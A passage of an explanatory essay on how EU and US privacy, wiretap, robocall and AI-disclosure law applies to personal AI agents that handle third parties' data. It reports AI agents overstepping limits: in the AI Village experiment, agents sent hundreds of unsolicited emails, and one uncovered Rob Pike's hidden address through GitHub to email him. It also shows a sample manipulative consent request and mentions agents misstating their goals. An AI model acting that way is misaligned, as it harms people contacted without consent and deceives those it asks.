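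If the provider is a controller for Ana's private holiday, it can't use the contract ground for Ben's passport number, because Ben is not a party to Ana's subscription. Unless it asks for his consent, its realistic option is legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's regulators, restates the test for this ground in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft about collecting training data. The processing must meet all three of the test's conditions.

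The processing must serve a **legitimate interest**, which can belong to the controller or to someone else. The provider wants to deliver the service it sells, and Ana wants her friends on the flight. Both interests are lawful and specific, so this condition is easy to meet. "Improving our products" would be a different interest, which the provider would have to test separately.

**Necessity.** The provider must need this processing to serve that interest. Many airlines sell a ticket without a passport number and collect it at check-in, where Ben can enter it himself, so the agent would have no need to look for it. Even if the airline requires the number at booking, the agent could ask Ben for it, which would also reduce the risk of sending an expired passport's number. Searching the inbox is hard to defend unless Ben can't be reached and the booking can't wait. In a similar example from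 the AEPD, an agent that needs to find out whether one employee is on a guest list can ask the organiser instead of downloading everyone's name.

Suppose Ben has confirmed that he is coming, but the fare expires in an hour and he cannot be reached because he is on a plane. The provider has to weigh the booking against Ben's interests and rights. Ben wants the seat and would expect the airline to see his passport eventually, but he emailed his passport number to Ana for another purpose, has no relationship with the provider, and would risk identity fraud if the number leaked. Safeguards can change the result. The provider has a reasonable case if the agent opens only that email, sends the number only to that airline, keeps no copy and tells Ben at once. It probably does not if the agent stores the number for Ana's next trip, since Ben may never travel with her again.

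The law is therefore a little more permissive than the advice to ask Ben, but only in a case with several unusual facts. Asking him also takes the provider little effort. If the provider asks for his consent and he refuses, it should not then send the number on the ground of legitimate interests, because this would show that his choice was never real. Even if it never asked, Ben has a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

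### Why Dev's remark needs more

Health data is one of the special categories of data that the GDPR prohibits processing unless one of a list of further conditions applies. The provider therefore needs both a lawful ground for using Dev's remark and one of these conditions. In *Lindqvist* the Court held that the mention of the colleague's foot was health data, so a casual remark in a chat can qualify. In a 2022 case the Court also included information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, because publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, asking the hotel for a medication fridge could count as disclosing Dev's health data.

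None of the further conditions resembles legitimate interests. One covers data that the person has manifestly made public, but a chat among four friends is not public. Another covers vital interests when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which applies to Dev's collapse at the hotel but not to his room booking. Others cover areas such as medical care, employment law and legal claims. For an ordinary booking, this leaves explicit consent, so the agent should ask Dev or leave the remark out.

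The law does not define "explicit", but European regulators take it to mean an express statement of consent. Dev would meet that standard by writing "yes, tell the hotel I need a fridge for my insulin", but not by merely mentioning insulin in the chat or failing to object when Ana says the agent will sort out the rooms.

The ICO expects agents to have difficulty obtaining explicit consent unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service works properly without the sensitive data. Dev must be able to keep his condition private and still get a room. The ICO adds that complex data flows make it harder to explain what an agent will do with the data and to remove it after the person withdraws consent. An agent may also infer a condition that nobody mentioned, and its provider would then be processing health data without having planned to. The ICO suggests that providers could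 set technical limits on such inferences instead of justifying them.

### Valid consent and the burden of proof

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. For ordinary data, no particular words are required, so Ben can consent by sending his passport number when the agent asks for it. But the agent must first have told him who will process the number and why, and that he can withdraw his consent. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, so if Ben agreed by text message, the provider can't make him create an account to withdraw.

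Hoofnagle and colleagues compare the standard for consent to the one for medical treatment, and argue that in many contexts this standard makes consent unusable as a legal ground. They think the law's drafters intended this, to stop people from signing away their protection by clicking "I agree" on terms they had not read. A person also cannot waive many of the GDPR's rules. Even after Ben agrees, the provider must collect no more than it needs, keep the number secure and delete it when the purpose has ended.

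The controller must be able to prove that the person consented. The Court of Justice applied this rule in 2020 to Orange România, a phone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that the customer had agreed, but the Court held that such a clause does not prove consent if the company's staff ticked the box before the customer signed. An agent's log entry is similar evidence, since it too comes from the party that wants the consent. If somebody else typed Ben's "yes", the provider bears the legal risk. The AEPD also warns that an agent may give consent in its user's name by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it.

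### Alice, Bob and Carol

Ana agreed to the provider's terms, and Ben may use the same agent and have agreed to them too, but their agreement does not count as Dev's consent. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, gives the example of an email company that analyses messages to target advertising. Alice and Bob both use it and consent to the analysis. Alice then sends Bob an email full of details about Carol. The company analyses and stores the message and learns a good deal about Carol, who has not consented.

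Under the GDPR, consent is a ground only for processing the data of the person who gives it. If Alice and Bob consent, an agent's provider can process their data on that ground, but it still needs a ground for processing Carol's, which need not be her consent. If Bob asks the agent when Carol's party is and it finds the date in an email from Alice, the provider can plausibly rely on legitimate interests. Always requiring Carol's consent would make it impossible for Bob to search his own email. But she still needs some protection, because otherwise any company could study her through her friends. The provider would struggle, for example, to justify building an advertising profile of Carol, who does not use the service and does not know that the profile exists.

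The study also agrees with the EU's data protection authorities that sending an email to a user of such a service does not amount to consenting to the analysis.

The same study proposed a limited household exception to the rules on confidential communications. It would cover processing only if the user specifically requested it, it did not disproportionately affect the other people in the conversation, and the company could not reuse the content for other purposes. The EU never adopted the law the exception was meant for, but the proposal still suits a personal agent. Under it, Ana's agent could find the dates of a trip in the chat but could not keep a file on each friend, because she never asked for one.

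### Telling people whose data came from someone else

Even a controller that doesn't need consent must usually tell people how it is using their data. If it got Ben's data from somewhere else, such as Ana's inbox, the GDPR requires it to tell him who it is, what it is using the data for and on what legal ground, who will receive the data, where it came from and what his rights are. It must do this within a reasonable time, at most a month. The deadline can be earlier for two things agents often do. If the controller uses the data to contact Ben, it must tell him by the first message. If it passes the data on, for example by sending his passport number to an airline, it must tell him by the time it first does so.

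The ICO calls using people's data without telling them "invisible processing", and stresses that organisations must tell people even if they have no direct relationship with them. It expects agents to make the problem worse, because they may seek out new information, reuse old information for new purposes and pass it to other agents without any human watching.

There are exceptions, including one where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under the EDPB's draft, someone who scrapes the web might not have to notify each person individually, depending on how they design the processing. A provider could argue the same about the thousands of people mentioned in passing in its users' emails. That argument would be much less convincing for Ben, because the agent has his address and may be writing to him anyway. Adding one or two sentences and a link to that message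 would do most of what is needed to inform him.

### New guidance and pending amendments

European regulators paid more attention to third parties during 2026. On 27 October the AEPD published *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, advice for individuals that partly makes up for the omission of domestic use from its February document. It lists five questions to ask before delegating a task to an agent, including whether the task affects anyone else. Hennis (2026) reports in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that, under the AEPD's eighth recommendation, the user's authorisation does not cover other people's data in contacts, chats and files. The advice is not a ruling, but it agrees with the reasoning about Carol.

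Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has more direct influence, because it leads EU supervision of many large technology companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, warns that people who write to someone with a connected agent are likely to be unaware of the agent. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages they obtained through agents, but they committed not to after the DPC told them this would breach the GDPR. The statement deals only with training, so it does not settle whether an agent may read the same messages to carry out a task. The DPC is still assessing other uses.

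The EU may change the law. On 21 October the member states agreed their position on a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a proposed new article that would expressly allow companies to process personal data on the ground of legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. Companies already rely on this ground for training, though its use is disputed. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), criticised this change for "creating massive loopholes for AI". The member states want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

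The word "operate" matters for agents because it would cover reading Ana's chat as well as training on it. But the proposed article refers to the existing ground, so a provider would presumably still have to show that processing Ben's number is necessary and strikes a fair balance. The proposal is not yet law. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

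### The contrast with US state law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Around twenty states have broad privacy laws, but most apply only to businesses above a certain size, so Ana would fall outside them without needing an exemption. These laws generally let a business use ordinary personal data without first finding a lawful ground, and give people rights to see their data, have it deleted or opt out of certain uses, such as its sale.

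Sensitive data gets stronger protection, but states differ in which data they count as sensitive and what they require. California counts a passport number as sensitive, which the GDPR does not, but it mostly gives Ben a right to limit how a business uses the number and doesn't require the business to ask him first. Opt-out rights like this are of little use to a third party who has never heard of the agent. Virginia requires consent before a covered business processes data that reveals a health diagnosis, and that consent must come from the person the data is about, so Ana could not consent for Dev. Washington has a separate health data law that also covers small businesses and lets individuals sue.

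## Legal rules for recording, calling and messaging people

Privacy statutes govern what a company does with information about people, but older laws also apply when Ana's agent phones the hotel. Legislators wrote wiretap laws to stop people from listening in on telephone lines, and robocall laws to stop machines from calling people without their consent. Both depend on the consent of people on the call, and courts are now deciding how they apply to software that talks and takes notes.

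### One-party and all-party consent

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting calls and other communications unless one party to the conversation consents. A person can therefore secretly record their own calls without breaking federal law. Most states have the same one-party rule, including New York and Texas. About a dozen, including California, Florida and Washington, require everyone in a private conversation to consent. European countries set their own rules. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without permission.

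According to the US Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, under federal law, one party's consent does not protect someone who intercepts a communication to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). Someone who tapes a call to blackmail the other speaker breaks the law, even though one speaker consented.

It is less clear whether the recording itself can count as the wrong. If it could, every secret recording that broke California's all-party rule would also break federal law, and the federal one-party rule would have very little effect there. In March 2026, a federal court in Washington state took the narrower view, requiring plausible allegations that a party intercepted the communications specifically to commit a separate wrong, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026).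 The case concerned a health network's website that allegedly passed patients' details to an advertising company.

### Sections 631, 632 and 632.7

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is a 1967 criminal statute that people can also sue under. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court gave the civil penalty as $5,000 or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater.

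*California Penal Code § 632* (2024), as reproduced by Justia, forbids recording a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. It excludes conversations that the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. In *Flanagan*, the court held that a conversation on any subject is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. A call to book a room can therefore be confidential, but usually not after the caller has announced that the call is being recorded.

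Section 632.7 protects calls on mobile and cordless phones, even if the conversation isn't confidential. The California Supreme Court has held that it binds the people on the call as well as outsiders (Akin Gump, *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*). But the section covers only five pairings of devices, such as a mobile phone and a landline. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge ruled for Papa John's and the company that ran its call centres, because the operators took calls over the internet on computers, which are not among the listed devices. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) calls the decision "a powerful shield" for companies, but still advises them to play a recording notice that callers cannot skip.

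AI agents also usually place calls over the internet, so the same argument could exclude many of their calls from section 632.7, but it would not exclude them from sections 631 or 632. Section 632 covers a conversation by telephone "or other device", and the law firm ZwillGen reports that the court in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) refused to limit section 631 to landlines.

Section 631 forbids anyone to learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties, even if they don't record it, and separately forbids using what they learn. People don't violate it by listening to their own conversations. Lawsuits over AI tools therefore often depend on whether the company behind the software counts as part of one side of the call or as an outsider.

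### Why the vendor's own use matters

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), Eliza Taylor alleged that she phoned a Domino's in California and gave her name, address and card details to an AI assistant run by ConverseNow, thinking she was speaking to the restaurant. The US District Court for the Northern District of California compared two older cases. In one, a man who taped his own phone call had not broken section 631. In the other, someone who secretly listened to a couple's call at the wife's request could be liable, because the husband did not know that anyone else was listening.

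ConverseNow argued that it was a tool Domino's used, like a tape recorder. Some courts accept this argument if the vendor only handles the data for its client. Others ask whether the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes. The judge applied the second test and allowed the case to proceed because ConverseNow's website and privacy policy described using calls to improve its products.

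The capability test can seem harsh, because a vendor may be liable for something it could do but hasn't done. Defenders of the test rely on the wording of section 631, which punishes the use of intercepted information in a separate clause. That clause would be redundant if listening became unlawful only once the vendor used what it heard. California's federal courts are still split. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that another of them applied the capability test in November 2025 to Invoca, whose software analyses customer calls.

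Federal law gives vendors an additional defence because it excludes interceptions by a communications provider in the ordinary course of its business. According to Farley and Saladrigas, a court in Illinois relied on this exclusion in January 2026 to dismiss a claim against RingCentral, which transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The court found that AI analysis was essential to the service RingCentral sold. The plaintiff did not bring a claim under state law.

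### Otter.ai

Otter.ai sells a notetaker that joins video meetings as a visible participant and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, who never had an Otter account, alleges that another participant's notetaker recorded him without his consent and that Otter used the conversation to train its models. The court has combined his case with three others.

The dispute is over who can consent to the recording. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Otter typically asks the meeting's host for permission to record but does not by default ask everyone else. The suit alleges that if the host has linked their accounts to Otter, the notetaker may join without asking anyone. Otter's terms tell account holders to make sure they have the necessary permissions, and the company argued in court that it merely acts for the account holder or host.

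Judge Eumi Lee rejected that argument at this stage. Her order of 13 August 2026 allows the main federal and California wiretap claims and an Illinois voiceprint claim to proceed (MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026)). She found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because it allegedly kept conversations and used them to develop its own products (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some of the privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them.

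Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the order does not establish that Otter did what the plaintiffs allege. But it does weaken the common assumption that one party's consent is enough to protect the vendor. O'Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, writes that the judge also found the tortious-purpose theory plausible. If that theory succeeds, the account holder's consent won't protect a vendor under federal law when it records people in order to exploit their conversations. O'Connell is a consultant to wealth managers rather than a lawyer in the case, but his account is consistent with the fact that the federal claim survived.

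### Chamberlain v. Granola

Otter's notetaker appears in a meeting's list of attendees, but Granola's software runs on one participant's computer and is not visible to the others. Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident who says she never used Granola, sued the company on 30 July 2026, alleging that it had intercepted her video calls. According to PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*, she alleges that the software captures audio from the user's microphone and any sound the computer plays, and sends both to a transcription company during the call. Granola's website allegedly promises customers that "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

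Chamberlain argues that people cannot consent to something they do not know about. Granola can alert the other people in a meeting with a chat message and a marker on the user's video, but the complaint alleges that both are off unless the user turns them on. It also alleges that, on some plans, Granola trains its models on meeting data by default. Users can opt out of future training, but the other people in the meeting have no setting for this.

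The person who switched Granola on consented, so the federal claim depends on the exception for criminal or tortious purposes. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on Granola's alleged violations of CIPA and other laws to defeat that consent. This argument looks vulnerable to the narrower reading of the exception, because the CIPA violation and the recording are largely the same act. Training on the conversations is a better candidate for a separate wrong. The Californian claims don't face this problem, because state law requires everyone's consent. The article, written in late October, reports no ruling on the complaint.

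### Thompson v. SoundHound AI

Giving notice may not solve the problem. In a suit filed in a California state court in late July 2026, a customer, Thompson, alleges that she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and SoundHound's voice agent answered. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes an allegation that the phone system sends such calls to SoundHound's servers before the caller hears any human greeting. The agent allegedly transcribed the conversation, took her name and card details, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models.

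Thompson concedes that she heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". According to Bleicher and Landis, she argues that the notice did not disclose that a separate AI company, SoundHound, was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes. To show that SoundHound is an outsider, she quotes its privacy policy, which allows it to use conversations to improve its services.

The notice probably helps SoundHound more under some sections than others. A caller who stays on the line after hearing it can hardly expect an unrecorded conversation, which makes her section 632 claim difficult. Staying on the line may also count as consent to recording under section 632.7, and SoundHound could argue that its servers are not one of the listed phones. But section 631 concerns who learns the contents of the call, and a caller who agrees to let a restaurant keep a recording has not obviously agreed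 to let another company train a product on it. The state court had not ruled on any of these questions by late October.

Google is relying on a more detailed notice in the *Ambriz* case. It argues that businesses using its call-centre software told callers about both the recording and the use of third-party service providers (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The plaintiffs answer that Google needed consent of its own and can't derive it from those businesses' policies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). Both sides were still filing briefs in September.

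A builder can avoid much of this dispute by preventing the vendor from using calls for anything except the task. A vendor's promise not to reuse calls is useful, but under the capability test it is safer if the vendor has no contractual right or technical means to do so. If the vendor does reuse calls, the notice should name the vendor and state the purpose.

### Calling people with an artificial voice

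An agent may need consent to call someone, as well as to record the conversation. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the law, ruled that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. Weeks earlier, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary election.

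The TCPA has no equivalent of Europe's household exemption, so it can apply to a private person's agent. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, which a court may triple if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The consent must come from the person called, and it depends on the kind of line and the purpose of the call:

| What the agent does | Consent it needs under the TCPA and the FCC's rules |
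|---|---|
| Calls a mobile phone with an AI voice, for something other than marketing | Prior express consent, which can be oral |
| Calls a mobile or home phone with an AI voice to sell something | Prior express written consent, which can be electronic |
| Calls a home landline with an AI voice, for something other than marketing | None for up to three calls in 30 days, if the person can opt out |
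| Calls a business landline with an AI voice | Generally none |
| Texts somebody in the principal's contacts | Usually none, though do-not-call rules may limit sales messages |

The rules for texts are easier to meet because the law restricts texts mainly when the sender uses an autodialer. The Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, and an agent that looks up Ben's number in Ana's contacts doesn't use one.

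A call to Ben's mobile is harder. The FCC has long held that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise. Ben gave his number to Ana, but he may not have expected a call from a synthetic voice. In 2014 the FCC considered a group-messaging service that relied on each group's organiser to obtain the members' consent. It ruled that an intermediary can convey a person's consent but can't give it on their behalf, and that the service remained liable if the consent did not exist. Ana can therefore pass on Ben's "yes", but her own permission isn't enough, so texting him first is simpler.

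Trial courts hearing TCPA lawsuits no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the statute. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that they must interpret it themselves, giving the agency's view appropriate respect. The FCC's ruling on AI voices will probably survive, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The requirement of written consent for marketing calls is less secure. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that the statute also allows oral consent. An agent that calls across the country should still get written consent, since courts elsewhere may disagree.

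People can also withdraw their consent. Under FCC rules in force since April 2025, they can do so in any reasonable way, including by replying "stop" to a text, and the caller must comply as soon as practicable and within ten business days at most. An agent that can hold a conversation should also recognize a withdrawal in ordinary words, such as "please don't call me again". In January 2026 the FCC postponed a broader rule until 31 January 2027. Under that rule, a withdrawal in response to one kind of message would also apply to the caller's unrelated automated calls and texts.

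### Unsolicited messages in Europe

The main EU rule is Article 13 of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which each member state has put into national law. It requires consent before anyone uses automated calling systems, email or text messages for direct marketing to individuals. An AI agent that phones people without human involvement to sell them something very likely counts as an automated calling system.

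A seller that obtained a customer's email address during a sale may send marketing for its own similar products without new consent. The seller must offer an easy, free way to refuse both when it collects the address and in every message. Senders may not conceal their identity in marketing emails. EU member states decide how far to protect companies from unsolicited marketing, so an agent that contacts businesses must follow each country's law.

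The directive's consent rule covers marketing, so it does not apply to a message asking Ben about dates. It could apply if Ana also rented out a flat and told her agent to find guests. The exception for existing customers might let the agent email previous guests about the same flat, but it would not cover emailing everyone in her address book.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

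Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, clearly and no later than the first interaction. This does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, text and other output so that software can detect it, though a 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with this duty.

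The duty protects everyone who interacts with the system, including people other than its user. If Ana's hotel were in Lisbon, the receptionist would be entitled to know that they were talking to an AI. The provider could not argue that this was obvious, because a good synthetic voice is hard to recognise. The duty falls on the provider, so it applies even if Ana is only arranging a holiday.

American rules on disclosing that an agent is an AI vary by state. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. The law doesn't cover phone calls, and because it requires intent, it probably doesn't apply to an agent that simply fails to mention that it is software. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose this when a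 customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professions to disclose it without being asked. For calls that use an artificial voice, FCC rules require the caller to state at the start who is responsible for the call, so the recipient learns whom the agent is calling for, but not necessarily that it is an AI.

A receptionist who knows that the caller is an AI may still assume that the software keeps no record of the conversation after it ends, so the agent has to mention the transcript as well.

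### The hotel call

Suppose Ana is in New York and the hotel is in Texas. Both states and federal law follow the one-party rule. Ana is not on the line, but the agent speaks for her and she asked for the transcript, so she is the obvious person to treat as the consenting party. None of the rulings described here decides whether her consent counts when an agent makes the call for a consumer. If it does, the agent may lawfully transcribe the call without telling the receptionist. The TCPA also permits the call if the hotel answers on a business landline. If a small guesthouse answers on a mobile, the agent needs prior express consent, which the owner has probably given by advertising the number for bookings.

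The provider loses some of this protection if it trains its models on the receptionist's words. A plaintiff could then argue, as in the Otter case, that Ana's consent doesn't cover a recording made for a tortious purpose. If the provider's servers are in California, the receptionist might also invoke section 631, which covers communications received anywhere in the state.

If the hotel is in California and Ana is still in New York, California's rule will probably apply. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage recorded calls from its office in Georgia, a one-party state, to clients in California. The California Supreme Court applied California law and noted that the firm could comply by telling clients about the recording at the start of the call. Ana's agent therefore has to mention the transcript before the conversation begins. A receptionist who stays on the line after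 a clear announcement has probably consented legally, but a spoken "yes" is better evidence.

If the receptionist says no, turning off the transcript may not be enough, because the agent still has to process speech in order to reply, and section 631 covers learning the contents of a call even if nobody stores them. The provider's legal position is much stronger if it processes the speech only to conduct the call, deletes it afterwards and cannot reuse it. If the provider can't meet those conditions, the agent should end the call and book online, or let Ana phone the hotel herself.

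The agent often won't know which of these situations it is in. A Texas hotel may send its calls to a reservations desk in California, and a mobile number's area code doesn't show where its owner is. The simplest policy is to use the Californian opening on every call. In a sentence or two, the agent can say that it is an AI calling for Ana, explain which company will process the transcript and why, and ask whether that is all right.

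## Asking for consent

Ana's agent asks the receptionist about the transcript during their call, but it still has to contact Ben. It must choose what to ask him, and where and when to send the message. Mistakes are hard to repair later, because even a genuine "yes" from Ben permits only what the agent asked about.

### What a request must contain

Ben should be able to decide without having to write back for more information. A complete request tells him:

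- who is asking and for whom, and that the sender is an AI
- exactly what the agent wants to do, and why
- which data it would use and who would receive them
- how long the permission lasts
- what happens if he refuses or doesn't answer
- how he can withdraw his consent, and when it will be too late for that to have any effect

Suppose the agent sends him this:

> Hi Ben! We're finalising your trip. Please confirm that we can use your travel documents and related details as needed. Reply YES now so you don't lose your seat!

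A better version, with invented company names, would be:

> Hi Ben, I'm Ana's AI assistant, run by Larkspur. May I send your passport number to Solano Air so it can issue your ticket for 14 May? The number is in an email you sent Ana in March. I'd send it only to Solano, on Thursday at noon, and wouldn't keep a copy. If you'd rather not, you can enter it yourself on Solano's site by Friday evening and keep your seat. If I don't hear from you, I won't send it. You can change your mind by replying here before Thursday noon. After that, you'd have to ask Solano to delete it. Ana can confirm that this message is real.

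In the first message, "we" could be Ana, the airline or a criminal. The second names the principal and the company, and Ben can check with Ana. This matters because people learn to distrust unexpected messages about passports. The agent also neither asks Ben to send the passport number nor includes it in the message, so nobody who glances at his phone can read it.

"Travel documents and related details as needed" could cover a visa, a date of birth or a copy of Ben's passport for the hotel. The better request covers only one number, one recipient and one ticket. It also gives the source of the number, so Ben can tell whether the passport has expired since March.

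An agent asking for consent must state its real purpose. In the model by Apeiron and colleagues, an agent chooses which goal to state publicly, and this may differ from its private goal. That is useful for modelling insincere agents, but a builder should not let a real agent misstate its goal. If Larkspur also wants to keep the number for future bookings, the agent must ask about that separately.

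In the first message, the agent also threatens Ben with losing his seat, although he could enter the number himself. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which openly appeals to a person's deliberation, from manipulation, which covertly undermines it. The agent may tell Ben about a real deadline, but it shouldn't invent one or hide the alternative. The agent also gives "YES" as the only reply in the first message, so Ben has to work out for himself how to refuse.

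The better request is longer, so Ben may not read all of it. The agent should therefore put the question near the top, as it does here, and move anything that wouldn't affect his decision to a linked page.

### A request is also a contact

Asking Ben about his passport takes him a minute and tells him little, since he already knows about the trip. Other requests reveal more. If Ana is secretly looking for a job, asking her former manager to be a referee reveals her search. If the trip is a surprise for Dev's birthday, asking Carla in the group chat to pay her share spoils it. The agent should check with Ana before it tells anyone something about her plans that they don't already know. If she says no, it must find a plan that doesn't need the other person's consent. It may not, for example, spend Carla's money without asking her because Ana wants to keep the trip secret.

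A request for consent can also reveal private information about the person who receives it. If an agent messages Dev, "May I tell the hotel about your insulin?", anyone who sees his lock screen would learn about his condition. The agent could instead ask him privately whether he needs anything in his room. He can then request a fridge without giving a reason, and the agent may never have to mention his health to anyone.

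The agent can reach Ben in three ways. The first is to have Ana ask him. The agent's provider then has no reason to use his contact details, and Ben can easily question the person asking. But a friend is harder to refuse than software, and Ana may shorten "one number, one airline" to "is it OK if my assistant books us in?". The agent also gets only her report of his answer.

The agent can write in a channel that Ana and Ben already use. Ben will recognise the conversation and can scroll up to see what he agreed to. He may mistake the agent for Ana, especially if it writes from her account, so it has to identify itself in the message. It should also use a private thread, since a group chat lets everyone see who refused.

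A message from a new channel, such as the agent's own email address, makes it clear that Ana isn't writing. But it looks more like fraud, and the agent may have to send it to an address that Ben gave out for something else. A new channel is reasonable for contacting a hotel that publishes an address for enquiries. For a friend, an existing private thread is usually best, with Ana approving the first message.

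The agent should ask Ben as soon as it can name the airline and the date, and before it pays for anything. An earlier request will be too vague. If the agent waits until a fare is about to expire, Ben will have to decide in a hurry because the agent planned poorly.

### Friend invitations

Regulators and courts have examined how companies contacted their users' friends. In 2020 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined the social network Twoo €50,000. Its *Decision on the merits 25/2020* (2020) describes a feature that copied a user's whole address book to the company's servers and emailed invitations to the contacts. Until July 2019, the site ticked every contact by default. Invited people could click "Register and reply" or read the message, but they had no button to decline.

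Twoo argued that the user's consent also covered the contacts' data. The regulator rejected this, saying that only parents and people with a legal mandate can consent for someone else. Twoo had kept the data for months. The regulator accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in helping users find people they knew, but said this justified only a brief "compare and forget" check, in which the company looks for existing members in an address book and immediately deletes everyone else's data.

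The Belgian Data Protection Authority also wrote in the decision that the GDPR does not allow a company to email third parties to obtain their consent. This could cause trouble for any agent that asks for consent because, read literally, it means a company would need someone's consent before asking for it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that the ruling puts platforms in "a near-impossible situation".

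A narrower reading is more plausible. Twoo was recruiting members with addresses it had no legal ground to store. Ana's agent would be writing to Ben about a trip he has already joined, and its provider can argue that legitimate interests justify a single such message without prior consent. The regulator also considered that users could still invite friends through channels those friends already used, which is another reason for the agent to write in the existing thread.

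The decision quotes four older conditions under which European regulators treated an invitation as a personal message from the user rather than as advertising. Nobody may put pressure on the sender or the recipient, the provider may not choose the recipients, the message must clearly identify the user who sends it, and that user must know its full content. Meeting these conditions did not make Twoo's emails to non-members lawful, but they are a useful minimum. An agent can easily break the second and fourth, because it often chooses the recipients and writes the text itself. Showing Ana the recipient and the draft fixes both problems.

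Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled against Facebook's "friend finder" on 14 January 2016, in a case brought by a federation of consumer organisations. According to Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice* (2016), the court held that invitation emails to non-members were harassing advertising, and that Facebook had misled users about how it would use their imported contacts. A footer inviting Ben to get his own agent could turn an agent's request to him into advertising, so the provider should leave such footers out.

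In the American case, LinkedIn's sign-up process offered to invite a new user's email contacts. If a contact didn't join, LinkedIn sent the same invitation again after one week and after two. Nine users sued. Judge Lucy Koh (2014), in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, found that they had consented to the first email, because a page with the question "Why not invite some people?" showed how many contacts were selected and let them skip the step. But LinkedIn had not told them about the reminders, so she let that part of the case continue. Repeated invitations to people who had not accepted could make the user look unable to "take the hint".

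LinkedIn settled, and Koh (2016), in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, approved a $13 million fund for about 20.8 million members. LinkedIn could still send two reminders, but it now told users about them and stopped sending them if the user withdrew the invitation. The case therefore did more for the senders than for the people who received the emails. The court considered whether users had agreed to the use of their names, not whether their contacts wanted three emails from LinkedIn. The narrow lesson for an agent is that Ana's approval of one message doesn't cover follow-ups.

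### The AI Village emails

In these cases people had at least clicked a button to send the invitations. In December 2025, AI agents chose the recipients themselves in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents with their own email accounts pursue goals set by the organisers. On 22 December the organisers asked ten agents to do "random acts of kindness". Under the instruction, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act counted only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it.

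The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. According to the project's AI-written summary, which warns that it may contain inaccuracies, they carefully checked that each email was sent and took people's silence as a good sign. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language, who responded with a furious public post. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which displays the author's email even if they have hidden it on their profile.

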